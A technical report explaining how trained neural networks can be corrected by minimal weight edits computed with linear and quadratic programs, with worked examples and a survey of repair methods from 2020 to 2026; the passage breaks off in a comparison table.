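# Small weight edits to a trained neural network by quadratic programming

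## The problem and its simplest quadratic program

Quadratic programming can be used to correct a trained neural network without retraining it. An engineer lists inputs on which the network gives wrong outputs, writes inequalities that the right outputs must satisfy, and has a solver compute the smallest change to some of the network's weights that makes the outputs satisfy every inequality. Much of the literature calls such a change a repair. This report uses the plainer word *edit* for any change to some weights of a trained network made without retraining. Since about 2020, researchers have used this and closely related methods on digit recognizers, aircraft collision-avoidance systems, robot controllers and, in 2026, language models.

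The simplest version changes only the network's last layer. It is small enough to work through by hand, yet it has most of the difficulties of the larger versions.

### Layers, weights and scores

A neural network computes its output in layers, and each number in a layer is a weighted sum of the numbers in the layer before. The multipliers in these sums are the weights, and training finds good values for them. In the hidden layers, those between input and output, each sum then passes through an activation function. A common choice is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The output layer usually has no activation function.

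*Minimal Modifications of Deep Neural Networks using Verification* (Goldberger, Adi and colleagues, 2020) gives an example network small enough to compute by hand. For the input (3, 4), the first hidden sum is 1·3 − 2·4 = −5, which the ReLU turns into 0. The second is 2·3 − 1·4 = 2, which the ReLU leaves unchanged. With hidden values (0, 2), the outputs are 1·0 − 1·2 = −2 and −1·0 + 1·2 = 2.

If the network is a classifier, each output is the score, or logit, of one label, and the network picks the label with the highest score, here label 2. The *logit gap* is the score of the wanted label minus the highest score of any other label, so it is negative whenever the network is wrong. If label 1 were the wanted label for (3, 4), the gap would be −4. A yes-or-no classifier can use a single score and answer yes when it is above zero.

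### Why not train it again?

The toy network has only eight weights. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) uses SqueezeNet, an image-recognition network with 727,626 weights, as its motivating example. SqueezeNet correctly labels 93.6% of the images in the standard ImageNet collection, but only 18% of those in a collection of natural photographs that tend to fool such networks. It labels one fox squirrel a sea lion with 99% confidence. Retraining from scratch with the failures added to the training data is the obvious remedy, but it takes days or weeks even for this fairly small network. The original data may also be unavailable because it contains private medical records, belongs to someone else, was deleted under a privacy rule, or was lost. Retraining can also change the network arbitrarily and introduce new mistakes.

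Fine-tuning, which continues training for a while on a small set of corrected examples, avoids the cost of full retraining and does not need the missing data. But as the network learns the new examples, it forgets things it knew, a problem Sotoudeh and Thakur call drawdown. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *WARP*, a method for editing Transformer text classifiers, trace this to the objective. Fine-tuning lowers the total error over all examples but does not constrain any single prediction. When it fails, the engineer also cannot tell whether no good set of weights exists or whether a different learning rate would have found one. A solver for linear or quadratic programs either returns a solution or establishes that the program it was given has none.

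Keeping the change small makes sense if the original network is mostly correct, because a network close to it should then be mostly correct too. Refaeli and Katz (2021) state this assumption explicitly in *Minimal Multi-Layer Modifications of Deep Neural Networks*. There is little reason to stay close to a network that is wrong nearly everywhere. Certification is another reason to keep the change small. According to *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026), engineers patch a network that fails certification, and the patch must be small enough that the rest of the safety case, the documented argument that the system is safe, still holds.

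### Specifications, and four ways to measure an edit

A *specification* is a rule that the outputs must satisfy for given inputs. Refaeli and Katz write it in general form as a set of linear inequalities on the output N(x) for each listed input x. "The output lies between 3 and 5" takes two inequalities, and "label 7 has the highest score" takes one for each other label. Some rules allow a choice, such as "any label except the present one", and these need additional techniques.

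The listed inputs form two groups. The *repair set* contains inputs on which the network violates the specification, and the edit must correct its behavior on them. The *preservation set*, which WARP calls the remain set, contains inputs on which the network behaves acceptably and must continue to do so. The engineer also chooses the *free weights*, which the solver may change, and all other weights stay fixed.

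Write d for the list of changes, one number for each free weight. Four measures of its size are in use:

- The L0 size is the number of weights that change at all.
- The L1 size is the sum of the absolute changes.
- The L2 size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, the ordinary length of d.
- The L-infinity size is the largest single change.

For d = (0.12, 0.24, 0) they come to 2, 0.36, about 0.27 and 0.24.

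Which edit is smallest depends on how size is measured. Goldberger and colleagues looked for the smallest change to a layer of 1,500 weights that would alter one particular prediction. In the case they plot, the smallest edit by the L-infinity measure changed almost every weight, each by at most about 0.32, while the smallest edit by the L1 measure changed one weight by about 35.

The measure of size also determines the type of optimization problem. A *linear program* (LP) minimizes a linear objective under linear constraints. The L-infinity size is not linear, but an LP can minimize it by adding an unknown M, requiring −M ≤ dᵢ ≤ M for every weight, and minimizing M. The same method works for the L1 size with one extra unknown per weight, as Sotoudeh and Thakur note, although Goldberger and colleagues had thought that its absolute values ruled out a linear program. The method does not work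 for the L0 size, because counting changed weights requires a yes-or-no unknown for each weight.

Measuring the weight change d by its L2 size gives a *quadratic program* (QP), which minimizes a quadratic objective under linear constraints. Nocedal and Wright's textbook chapter *Quadratic Programming* writes the objective as ½xᵀGx + cᵀx, where x holds the unknowns, the matrix G holds the coefficients of their squares and products, and c holds those of the linear terms. If the objective never curves downward, the program is convex, and the chapter describes it as about as hard to solve as a linear program. If the objective curves downward in some direction, it may have several local minima, and a solver can get stuck in one that is not the lowest. Minimizing half the squared length of d is the simplest case, because G is the identity matrix and c is zero. The objective is then a round bowl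 with its minimum at d = 0, where the weights are unchanged.

### Why the last layer gives a convex program

The constraints are linear in the unknown changes. If only the last layer is edited, the numbers h that arrive at it are constants for each listed input. The score of label j is wⱼ·h plus a constant, where wⱼ is that label's row of weights and the dot means multiplying entry by entry and adding up. If the edit changes the row by dⱼ, the score changes by dⱼ·h. This is linear in dⱼ because no unknown multiplies another and no ReLU follows the last layer.

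Now suppose label y must beat label j by at least m on this input. The present lead of y over j is (w_y − wⱼ)·h, so the edit has to satisfy

d_y·h − dⱼ·h ≥ m − (w_y − wⱼ)·h.

The right side is a known number, the shortfall. The left side is a fixed vector times the unknown d; the vector has h in the places that belong to label y, −h in those that belong to label j, and zeros elsewhere. Every inequality in the specification, for every listed input, turns into one such row. Stack the rows into a matrix A and the shortfalls into a vector b, and the whole problem reads

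minimize ½‖d‖² subject to A d ≥ b.

That is a convex QP, with no approximation. *FORGE* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) solves a program of this form on the last layer of language models, where each possible next word or word fragment has its own score. *Local Repair of Neural Networks Using Optimization* (Majd, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) also derives a QP for the last layer, but mainly minimizes the network's error on sample data instead of the size of the edit.

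The argument fails for earlier layers. If all eight weights of the toy network can change, by amounts w₁ to w₈, its first output contains the term (1 + w₅)·ReLU(3(1 + w₁) + 4(−2 + w₃)), which multiplies an expression in w₅ by a ReLU of w₁ and w₃. If only one hidden layer can change, these products disappear, but the ReLUs still make the output nonlinear in the changes. An exact program then needs unknowns restricted to 0 and 1 to switch each ReLU on or off.

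### What the smallest edit looks like

The solution of the last-layer QP has a definite shape, and a short derivation brings it out. Give each constraint aᵢ·d ≥ bᵢ a multiplier λᵢ and form the Lagrangian

½‖d‖² − Σ λᵢ(aᵢ·d − bᵢ).

Setting the Lagrangian's derivative with respect to d to zero gives d − Σ λᵢaᵢ = 0, or d = Aᵀλ. The remaining optimality conditions are that d satisfies the constraints, that no λᵢ is negative, and that λᵢ is zero for every constraint that d satisfies with strict inequality. *Convex Optimization*, by Boyd and Vandenberghe, sets out these conditions for convex problems in general.

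The smallest edit d is a weighted sum of the constraint vectors aᵢ, with no negative weights. If d had a part at right angles to all the constraint vectors, deleting that part would shorten the edit without changing any product aᵢ·d.

For this program the conditions are also sufficient. Take any other edit e that satisfies the constraints. Expanding the square gives

½‖e‖² = ½‖d‖² + d·(e − d) + ½‖e − d‖².

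The middle term equals Σ λᵢ(aᵢ·e − aᵢ·d). Whenever λᵢ is positive, aᵢ·d equals bᵢ and aᵢ·e is at least bᵢ, so the sum cannot be negative. Therefore e is longer than d unless they are equal, which means the smallest edit is unique. This is the textbook chapter's proof, specialized to this objective.

The constraint vectors are made of the hidden values h of the listed inputs, so the edit is built only from those values. The solver can also work with the multipliers λ instead of the weights. It maximizes b·λ − ½λᵀAAᵀλ over non-negative λ, then recovers d. With 50 constraints on a layer of a million weights, the solver has only 50 unknowns, or *decision variables*, but the edit may still change every weight.

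With one constraint, no solver is necessary. The multiplier is the shortfall divided by the squared length of the constraint vector, and the edit is that multiplier times the vector. Crammer, Dekel and colleagues (2006), in *Online Passive-Aggressive Algorithms*, derived this rule for linear classifiers that learn from one example at a time. The last layer of a deep network is a linear classifier of the hidden values it receives, so the rule applies to it unchanged.

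### Two inputs, worked through

Take a yes-or-no classifier whose last layer has three weights, w = (0.1, −0.3, 0.1). Its score is w·h, and a positive score means yes.

Input A reaches the last layer as h = (1, 2, 0) and scores 0.1 − 0.6 = −0.5. The correct answer is yes, and the specification requires a score of at least 0.1. Input B reaches the last layer as h = (0, 1, 1) and scores −0.3 + 0.1 = −0.2, so the network correctly answers no.

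Suppose the engineer lists only input A. The shortfall is 0.6 and the squared length of (1, 2, 0) is 5, so the multiplier is 0.12 and the edit is (0.12, 0.24, 0). Input A now scores exactly 0.1, and by the proof above, no smaller edit achieves this. But the second weight also affects the score of input B, which rises by 0.24 to 0.04, so B's answer changes from a correct no to an incorrect yes.

An edit of the form λh_A changes any other input's score by λ times h_A·h, so the damage grows with the overlap between the two inputs' hidden values. If those values come from ReLUs, they are never negative, so the overlap is never negative either. Raising input A's score this way can then only raise other scores or leave them unchanged.

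The cure is to list input B as well. Say its score must stay at or below −0.1. It stands at −0.2, so the edit may raise it by at most 0.1, or in the form the program uses, −d·(0, 1, 1) ≥ −0.1. The QP now has two rows:

- d₁ + 2d₂ ≥ 0.6, for input A
- −d₂ − d₃ ≥ −0.1, for input B

Which of the constraints hold with equality at the solution? With two of them one can try every case. If neither does, d is zero and input A stays wrong. If only the first does, the result is the edit just computed, which breaks the second. If only the second does, its multiplier comes out negative, which the conditions forbid. So both hold with equality. Putting d = λ_A(1, 2, 0) + λ_B(0, −1, −1) into them gives

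5λ_A − 2λ_B = 0.6 and −2λ_A + 2λ_B = −0.1.

Adding the equations yields 3λ_A = 0.5, so λ_A is about 0.167 and λ_B about 0.117. The edit is roughly (0.167, 0.217, −0.117).

| Edit | Weights afterwards | Score of input A | Score of input B | Squared L2 size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0.1, −0.3, 0.1) | −0.5 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Smallest for input A alone | (0.22, −0.06, 0.1) | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.072 |
| Smallest for both inputs | (0.267, −0.083, −0.017) | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.088 |

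The solver lowers the third weight to bring the output for input B back down. This does not affect input A, whose third hidden value is zero. The first weight, which does not affect input B, now accounts for more of the increase in input A's output. The resulting edit is only about 11% longer than the one that broke input B.

Boyd and Vandenberghe show that each multiplier gives the rate at which the best objective value worsens as its constraint tightens. Requiring 0.11 of input A instead of 0.10 would add about 0.0017 to half the squared size of the edit, and holding input B to −0.11 would add about 0.0012. A constraint with a multiplier of zero can be removed without changing the edit. For example, if input B had been allowed to rise as far as 0.1, the edit for input A alone would have satisfied B's constraint. An engineer with hundreds of constraints can use the large multipliers to find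 the inputs that are making the edit big.

The problem remains if we measure the edit's size differently. Under the L-infinity measure, the smallest edit for input A alone raises the first two weights by 0.2 each. The third weight can then change by anything from −0.2 to 0.2 without affecting the edit's size, so input B can end up anywhere from −0.2 to 0.2, depending on which smallest edit the solver returns. Under the L2 measure, the smallest edit is always unique.

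In real networks, small edits can considerably reduce accuracy. Goldberger and colleagues worked with a digit recognizer of 97% accuracy whose makers had trained it to give odd labels to 100 secret images, a watermark that would let an owner prove the network was theirs. For each image, they computed the smallest last-layer edit that removed its odd label, without any constraint to protect accuracy on ordinary digits. Across the 100 images, the smallest edits by the L-infinity measure left an average accuracy of 87%. The smallest by the L1 measure left an average of 94%, but one of them reduced accuracy to 56%. Majd and colleagues conclude that, in general, staying close to the old weights is not enough to preserve the old performance. Limiting the size of an edit only loosely limits the change in the outputs, because large hidden values multiply the weight changes.

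Preservation constraints protect only the listed inputs, so the QP gives a *pointwise guarantee*. For example, an unlisted input with hidden values (2, 1, 0) scores −0.1 before the edit that satisfies both constraints and 0.45 after it. A *region guarantee*, which covers every input in a continuous region, takes more work.

### When no edit exists

Adding constraints eventually leads to conflict. Set input B aside and suppose two other inputs, E and F, reach the last layer as (1, 1, 0) and (1, 3, 0). Their scores are −0.2 and −0.8, so both are correctly classified as "no", and both scores must stay at or below zero. Input A, at (1, 2, 0), lies halfway between them. Because scores are linear in h, A's score is the average of theirs whatever the weights are, so it cannot reach 0.1 if neither of theirs is positive. An edit can correct A while satisfying the constraint on E or the one on F, but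 not both. With both constraints the program is *infeasible*, meaning that no edit satisfies all the constraints.

A solver can prove that these constraints conflict. Adding twice the constraint for input A to the constraints for E and F gives 0 ≥ 0.2, since the left sides cancel, 2·(1, 2, 0) − (1, 1, 0) − (1, 3, 0) = 0, and the right sides sum to 1.2 − 0.2 − 0.8 = 0.2. Boyd and Vandenberghe present the general result, a theorem of alternatives, of which Farkas' lemma is the best-known case. For linear constraints, either some d satisfies them all or some combination with non-negative multipliers gives such a contradiction. The multipliers also show which inputs are in conflict.

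Such a contradiction can arise only if the constraint vectors are linearly dependent, meaning that some linear combination of them, with coefficients not all zero, equals zero. If they are independent, an edit exists whatever the shortfalls are. When there are more constraints than free weights, the vectors must be dependent, so the constraints can conflict. Hsu and colleagues give this as their reason for moving away from the last layer in WARP. A text classifier with two to five labels has few weights there, and a growing repair set soon overconstrains them. The language models in FORGE have a row of weights for every entry in a large vocabulary, and Hsu and colleagues report that infeasibility almost never occurs there.

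### Slack and margins

When the constraints conflict, the engineer can relax some of them and penalize the violations. A *slack variable* ξ ≥ 0 turns the constraint aᵢ·d ≥ bᵢ into aᵢ·d + ξ ≥ bᵢ, and the objective gains a penalty term p·ξ, which adds p for each unit by which the edit misses the target. The program remains a convex QP.

Crammer and colleagues solved the one-constraint case in closed form. The multiplier is the same as before, except that it can never exceed the penalty p. For input A alone, the full correction has a multiplier of 0.12. If p is at least 0.12, the edit is (0.12, 0.24, 0), the same as without slack. At p = 0.05 it shrinks to (0.05, 0.10, 0), and input A gets only halfway to zero, to −0.25. If the penalty applies to the square of the miss instead, the edit always falls a little short, however large p is. They introduced slack to handle mislabeled data. A rule that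 must satisfy every example can ruin a good classifier to fit one wrong label, and capping the multiplier limits how much a single bad example can change the weights. The same risk applies to a repair set compiled in a hurry, which may contain wrong entries.

Choosing where to allow slack means choosing which failures to tolerate. WARP allows it on the repair set but not on the preservation set, so when the two conflict, a known mistake stays partly uncorrected and every preservation constraint still holds. With inputs A, E and F and a large enough penalty on slack, this rule produces the edit (−0.1, 0.3, 0), which raises E and F to zero, the most their constraints allow, and brings A only to zero. This program always has a solution if the preserved inputs already satisfy their constraints, because making no edit and using enough slack satisfies every constraint. However, a returned edit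 doesn't prove that the mistakes were corrected, so the user has to check that the slacks are zero. The QP in FORGE has no slack, so solving it either gives an edit that meets every constraint or shows that none exists.

The thresholds of 0.1 and −0.1 in the example include a *margin*, the amount by which a constraint must be met beyond the bare minimum. Input A counts as a yes if it scores above zero, and the margin raises that requirement to at least 0.1. Linear and quadratic programs allow "at least" constraints but not "strictly more than" constraints, so without a margin the solver stops exactly at the boundary. In the example, margins of zero would give the edit (0.1, 0.2, 0), which leaves both inputs with a score of exactly 0 and the classifier with no answer for either. Refaeli and Katz add a small gap to their constraints to avoid such ties.

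A margin also leaves room for rounding. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* describes existing repair tools as searching over continuous weights and then rounding the result. Rounding can break a constraint that holds with equality. If the two-input edit is truncated to two decimals, (0.16, 0.21, −0.11), input A scores 0.08, which is below the margin but still a yes.

Wider margins require larger edits. In the example, the squared size of the edit is 0.05 with both margins at zero, 0.088 with both at 0.1, and 0.163 with both at 0.2. Wider margins also shrink the set of edits that satisfy the constraints, so a program that is feasible with a margin of 0.1 may have no solution with a margin of 0.5.

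## The first provably smallest edits, 2020–2021

Goldberger and colleagues found their smallest edits with a verification tool. Such a tool takes a finished network, a range of inputs and a condition on the outputs. It either finds an input in the range whose output meets the condition or proves that none exists. Engineers usually make the condition describe a bad output, so a proof shows that no input in the range produces one. In that use, the tool searches for an unknown input to a network whose weights are known, whereas editing a network means searching for new weights when the inputs are known.

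### Weight changes as inputs

If only one layer can change, the two problems have the same form. In the toy network with the input (3, 4), changing the four first-layer weights by w₁ to w₄ makes the two hidden sums 3w₁ + 4w₃ − 5 and 3w₂ + 4w₄ + 2. A network with w₁ to w₄ as its inputs and 3s and 4s as its weights would compute exactly these sums. Goldberger and colleagues build that second network, attach the unchanged later layers to it, and give it to the verification tool. The tool checks whether any values of w₁ to w₄ between −δ and δ make label 1 score at least as high as label 2. If it finds such values, they are the edit. If it proves there are none, every edit of that layer that works must change some weight by more than δ. A binary search over δ then finds the smallest edit to within a chosen tolerance.

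For this input the smallest δ is 2/7, at which the edit can switch the second hidden unit off, leaving both scores at zero and the two labels tied. For label 1 to score higher than the other label, δ must exceed 5/7, because the first hidden unit can turn on only above that size. The required size jumps when a ReLU has to change state, and these jumps make hidden layers hard. Each additional listed input also adds a copy of the network to the query. Verification is NP-complete, so the time to answer a query can grow exponentially with its size.

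When only the last layer is edited, no ReLU remains in the query, so under the L-infinity measure it becomes a linear program. Solving it for the toy network gives an edit whose largest weight change is 1.

Most of the experiments stayed in the last layer for this reason. Goldberger and colleagues wanted to know how hard a thief would find it to remove the 100 watermarks from their digit recognizer. For a single watermark they accepted any label except the planted one, and the smallest edit always moved the image to the label with the second-highest score. Some watermarks were much tougher than others. By the L1 measure the edits ranged from 21.6 to 35.9. Removing several at once cost far more accuracy:

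| Watermarks removed together | Average accuracy, smallest L-infinity edit | Average accuracy, smallest L1 edit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 97% |
| 2 | 79% | 90% |
| 5 | 59% | 86% |
| 25 | 9% | not attempted |
| 100 | 5% | not attempted |

The L1 runs stopped at five watermarks because the verification tool became too slow. In one run, an edit meant to remove five watermarks removed 80 with no significant loss of accuracy, so the watermarks evidently depended on some of the same weights. Goldberger and colleagues concluded that 100 watermarks were enough to protect this network, since removing them all left it useless. This holds only against a thief who uses their method, which had no constraint to preserve the network's accuracy on ordinary digits.

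Their other experiment dealt with a real bug in ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. One proposed version of the system uses 45 small networks, and earlier verification work had found an input on which one of them broke a rule about when to advise a weak turn or no turn. Goldberger and colleagues wanted the rule to hold for all inputs, so they computed the smallest edit that corrected the known failures, verified the edited network, added any new failure to the list, and started again from the original weights. If this process ends, its last edit is the smallest one that satisfies the rule everywhere, because any other edit that does so must also correct the listed failures, so it can't be smaller.

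The first two edits changed one weight each, and the third changed two. The loop never finished, because the researchers stopped the tool after several days while it was still verifying the third edit. The failures it had found were far apart, which suggests that the fault was not a small, local one.

### Cutting the network in two

Editing two layers at once multiplies unknowns together, which the verification method cannot handle. Refaeli and Katz avoided these products by cutting the network at a hidden layer. Their tool, 3M-DNN, first picks the values that this layer should take for each listed input. It then uses the method of Goldberger and colleagues to find two single-layer edits, one that makes the first half of the network produce those values and one that makes the second half turn them into the right answer. The tool repeats this with other values for the cut layer until time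 runs out, and keeps the pair of edits with the smallest total size.

Their toy example has one input and two separate paths through three hidden layers. For the input 1, the hidden values are (1, 1), then (0.01, 100), then (10, 1). Label 1 scores the sum of the last pair, 11, and label 2 scores −11. The edit must make label 2 win by 0.1. If only one layer can be edited, the smallest edit by the L1 measure changes label 1's weight on the hidden value 10 from 1 to −1.21, a change of 2.21. Label 1 then scores −11.1, which is 0.1 below label 2.

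With two layers, the tool cuts the network at the second hidden layer and sets a target of (0, 100) there instead of (0.01, 100). Changing one weight from 0.01 to 0 meets this target. The rest of that path multiplies its value by 1,000, so this change of 0.01 turns the last hidden layer from (10, 1) into (0, 1). Label 1 now scores 1. Raising one of label 2's weights from −1 to 1.1, a change of 2.1, gives label 2 a score of 1.1 and brings the total change to 2.11.

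Refaeli and Katz point out that 2.11 may not be the minimum, and a smaller edit does exist. Shutting off the other path also takes a change of 0.01 and leaves (10, 0). An output weight then has to change by only 2.01, for a total of 2.02. The tool cannot find this edit with its cut at the second hidden layer, because both changes fall in the same half. Each half's edit is therefore provably minimal for the chosen values, but a heuristic search chooses those values and the cut.

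Editing two layers instead of one gained little on a real network. Refaeli and Katz corrected 2,000 images, each separately, on a digit recognizer with six hidden layers of 20 units. The largest weight change averaged 0.0305 with two layers and 0.0307 with one, and average accuracy was 93.97% with two layers and 93.94% with one. The one-layer edit usually took less than a minute, while the two-layer search had a limit of 1,000 seconds. A single trial with three layers ran for an hour and found only a much larger edit, with a largest weight change of 0.25.

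### Separating the switches from the values

Sotoudeh and Thakur found that hidden layers are hard to edit because each weight helps determine both which inputs turn a ReLU on and what value the ReLU outputs when it is on.

Sotoudeh and Thakur's example network has one input x and three hidden units, which compute ReLU(−x), ReLU(x) and ReLU(x − 1). The output is the third unit minus the first two. Between 0 and 1 only the second unit is on, and above 1 the third is on too. Doubling the third unit's weight on x makes it compute ReLU(2x − 1), which doubles its slope and also turns it on at 0.5 instead of 1. The weight now affects the output at x = 0.8, where it previously had no effect. Any program for the smallest edit has to track which units the edit switches on or off.

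Their method runs two copies of the network side by side. The activation copy keeps the original weights and determines which ReLUs are on for a given input. The value copy computes the output. Each of its units passes on its sum, even a negative one, when the corresponding unit in the activation copy is on, and outputs zero otherwise. Before any edit, the two copies have the same weights, so the pair computes the same output as the original network. The edit changes only the value copy, so it doesn't change which ReLUs are on for any input.

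Suppose the rule is that the output must lie between −1 and −0.8 at x = 0.5, and between −0.2 and 0 at x = 1.5. The original outputs are −0.5 and −1. Let Δ₁, Δ₂ and Δ₃ be the changes to the three units' weights on x, and Δ₄ the change to the third unit's constant. At 0.5 only the second unit is on, and the output is

−0.5 − 0.5Δ₂.

At 1.5 the second and third units are on, and the output is

−1 − 1.5Δ₂ + 1.5Δ₃ + Δ₄.

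Both are linear in the unknowns, so the rule becomes four linear inequalities. The smallest edit in the L1 norm sets Δ₂ = 0.6 and Δ₃ = 1.133 and leaves the other two unknowns at zero. This edit changes the outputs to −0.8 and −0.2.

The same reasoning works for a layer at any depth. For each listed input, the layers before the edited one produce constants, and the layers after it amount to one fixed linear map because every ReLU's state is fixed. The output is therefore N(x) + JΔ, where J is the Jacobian, the table of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the layer's weights. This formula is exact for changes of any size, whereas such formulas are ordinarily approximations for small changes. The algorithm computes N(x) and J for each listed input, writes the specification as inequalities in Δ, and passes them to an LP solver. Sotoudeh and Thakur extend the method to smooth activation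 functions such as tanh by giving each unit in the value copy the tangent line at the input to the corresponding unit in the other copy.

Even with the switches fixed, changes to two layers would multiply each other. If the solver finds the program infeasible, this proves only that no edit of that layer works in the value copy. An edit of the same layer might still work in an ordinary network, where the switches can change.

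### Which layers worked

For the main test on listed inputs, Sotoudeh and Thakur restricted SqueezeNet to nine kinds of object and used up to 752 natural photographs of the sort that tend to fool it. They tried editing each of ten layers separately. With 100, 200 or 400 photographs, every layer had an edit that corrected them all. With all 752, the solver found such an edit for seven layers, proved that none existed for two, and ran out of time on the last.

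Editing an early layer could lower the network's accuracy on ordinary photographs much more than editing a late one. Editing the best layer lowered accuracy by 1.1 to 5.3 percentage points, depending on how many photographs the edit had to correct. Fine-tuning the whole network until it got the same photographs right lowered it by 8.2 to 15.4 points. Correcting all 752 photographs took eight and a half minutes by editing the best layer and one to three hours by fine-tuning.

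These figures somewhat overstate the LP's performance, because Sotoudeh and Thakur chose the best layer using the same 500 or so ordinary photographs on which they reported the loss in accuracy. Trying all ten layers one after another took over four hours. A milder form of fine-tuning, which changed one layer and stopped early, lost no accuracy but left more than 70% of the difficult photographs misclassified.

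Sotoudeh and Thakur also returned to an ACAS Xu network, this time with a specification that covered whole two-dimensional slices of the input space. Only the last layer had an edit that satisfied it. That edit took 21 seconds and left the network correct on all 5,466 test inputs that it had handled correctly before. Sotoudeh and Thakur contrast this with the days that Goldberger and colleagues spent on three inputs. But Goldberger and colleagues had a different task, because they wanted their rule to hold throughout a five-dimensional space, and they were waiting for an edit to be verified when they gave up.

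### Linear and quadratic objectives

Goldberger and colleagues, Refaeli and Katz, and Sotoudeh and Thakur all measured the size of an edit by its L1 or L-infinity norm. The two-copy network produces inequalities of the same form as those for the last layer, A d ≥ b, so minimizing ½‖Δ‖² instead, under the same constraints, gives a convex QP for any single layer.

The objective does change which edit the solver returns. These are the smallest edits of the three-unit network by each measure:

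| Measure minimized | Edit (Δ₁, Δ₂, Δ₃, Δ₄) | L1 size | L2 size | L-infinity size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | (0, 0.6, 1.133, 0) | 1.73 | 1.28 | 1.13 |
| L2 | (0, 0.6, 0.785, 0.523) | 1.91 | 1.12 | 0.78 |
| L-infinity | (0, 0.6, 0.68, 0.68) | 1.96 | 1.13 | 0.68 |

All three objectives set Δ₂ to 0.6, because no other weight affects the output at 0.5. They differ in how they raise the output at 1.5, where a unit of Δ₃ adds 1.5 and a unit of Δ₄ adds 1. The L1 objective puts the whole correction on Δ₃. The L2 objective makes Δ₃ and Δ₄ proportional to their effects, and the L-infinity objective makes them equal. As in the last layer, the smallest L-infinity edit is not unique, since Δ₁ could take any value between −0.68 and 0.68 without making the edit larger.

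An L1 edit makes sense if the engineer wants to change few weights, and an L-infinity edit if no weight may change by much. The L2 norm penalizes one large change more than several small ones with the same total size.

Both the LP and the QP are convex, so solvers can find a best answer to either in polynomial time. The edits that satisfy the inequalities form a single convex set with flat sides. If this set has corners and the LP has a best answer, at least one best answer is at a corner. The QP's best answer is the point in the set closest to zero in Euclidean distance, which can be in the middle of a side. In the hidden-layer problem that Goldberger and colleagues posed, each combination of ReLU states has its own set of workable edits, and the union of these sets is generally not convex.

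### The jump, and a patch to avoid it

Fixing the switches can make the output jump. In the original three-unit network, the third unit comes on at x = 1, where its value is zero, so the output bends there but does not jump. After the smallest L1 edit, the unit still comes on at x = 1, but its value there is 1.133, so the output jumps from −1.6 just below 1 to −0.467 just above it. The L2 and L-infinity edits produce larger jumps, of 1.31 and 1.36.

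Fu and Li (2021), in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, objected that the two-copy network may compute a discontinuous function after an edit, whereas a ReLU network always computes a continuous one. This may matter little for a classifier, since its label already changes abruptly at a boundary. But in a controller, an arbitrarily small change in a sensor reading could produce a large change in the command.

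Fu and Li also raised a broader objection that a small change in the weights can alter the output for inputs far from the one that needed correcting. This applies to every method described so far. Their method, REASSURE, therefore leaves the weights unchanged and adds a small extra network whose output is zero almost everywhere.

It relies on the fact that a ReLU network is linear in pieces. All inputs that switch the same ReLUs on form a *linear region*, a block with flat sides within which the output is a linear function of the input. REASSURE finds the region A around a faulty input and builds two parts:

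- The patch p(x) = cx + d is a linear function. An LP chooses c and d so that the network's output plus p(x) obeys the specification throughout A, while the largest value of |p(x)| in A is as small as possible.
- The support network g(x) equals 1 inside A and falls to 0 just outside it. The engineer sets how steeply it falls.

With K at least as large as |p(x)| can ever be, the final correction is

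ReLU(p(x) + K·g(x) − K) − ReLU(−p(x) + K·g(x) − K).

Inside A, g is 1, so the Ks cancel and the expression equals p(x). Where g is 0, both ReLUs output 0, so the correction is 0. In the thin strip between these regions, the correction fades continuously to 0.

Fu and Li's worked example is the network ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 1) + ReLU(2x₁ − x₂), whose output must stay between 0 and 2 when both inputs lie between 0 and 1. The output exceeds 2 in part of the region where both ReLUs are active, and reaches 3 at the corner (1, 1). Their patch for this region, −½x₁ − ½x₂, lowers the output to 2 at that corner, but also lowers it from 0 to −0.3 at (0.2, 0.4), below the allowed minimum. The patch 0.25 − 1.25x₁ keeps the output within bounds throughout the region. It changes the output by at most 1, and no valid patch can have a smaller maximum change, because the output at (1, 1) must fall by at least 1.

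"Smallest" here refers to the change in the network's output. Fu and Li minimize the largest such change, regardless of how many weights they add. They prove that, if the support network is steep enough, no other ReLU network that is linear on A and satisfies the specification is closer to the original.

On the watermarked digit recognizer, REASSURE removed all 100 watermarks and accuracy stayed at 96.8%, whereas Goldberger and colleagues' edit had reduced it to 5%. A thief willing to add to the network could therefore remove every watermark and keep it working.

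In another experiment, Fu and Li took a digit recognizer that was right on 98.0% of test images and used REASSURE to correct 100 of its mistakes from the same test set. Accuracy rose to 99.0%. The standard test set has 10,000 images, so the 100 corrected images alone would account for the gain. The two-copy method, applied to the first hidden layer, also corrected all 100, but accuracy fell to 96.1%. REASSURE did no damage here, but there is also no sign that such a precise edit improved the network's answers on similar images.

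### Keeping an ordinary network

Tao, Nawas and colleagues, including Thakur, answered the objection about continuity without adding a patch in *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2023). Their method changes the weights of an ordinary network and returns an ordinary network, which is continuous by construction and runs on existing software.

Copying the two-copy edit back into a single network does not work. The solver computed the edit with the third unit of the three-unit example off at x = 0.5. In a single network with Δ₂ = 0.6 and Δ₃ = 1.133, that unit would compute ReLU(2.133x − 1), which is slightly on at x = 0.5. The output would be −0.733, above the rule's limit of −0.8.

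Tao and colleagues turn the assumption into a constraint. For each listed input and each ReLU, they note whether the ReLU should be on or off and add an inequality that keeps it so: its sum must be at least zero if it is on, and below zero if it is off. Any edit that satisfies these inequalities leaves the ReLUs in the assumed states, so the linear formula for the output is correct for the ordinary network as well. In the example, the new inequality for the third unit at x = 0.5 is

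0.5(1 + Δ₃) + (Δ₄ − 1) ≤ 0,

where a value of exactly zero does no harm. The smallest L1 edit becomes (0, 0.6, 1.2, −0.1). It costs 1.9 instead of 1.73, meets the rule at both inputs, and has no jump.

The method can also change the biases of all later layers along with one layer's weights. Biases are constants added to the sums, and they don't multiply any other unknown, so the program stays linear. Tao and colleagues minimize a combination of the L1 and L-infinity sizes of the changes in both the weights and the outputs.

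They compared the methods on three digit recognizers, each of which had to classify 100 fog-covered digits correctly. The first column gives the number of layers and the width of the hidden layers. "Gain" is the improvement on 9,000 other foggy digits, and "loss" is the drop on clear ones, both in percentage points.

| Network | Tao and colleagues: loss, gain, time | Two-copy network: loss, gain, time | REASSURE: loss, gain, time |
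|---|---|---|---|
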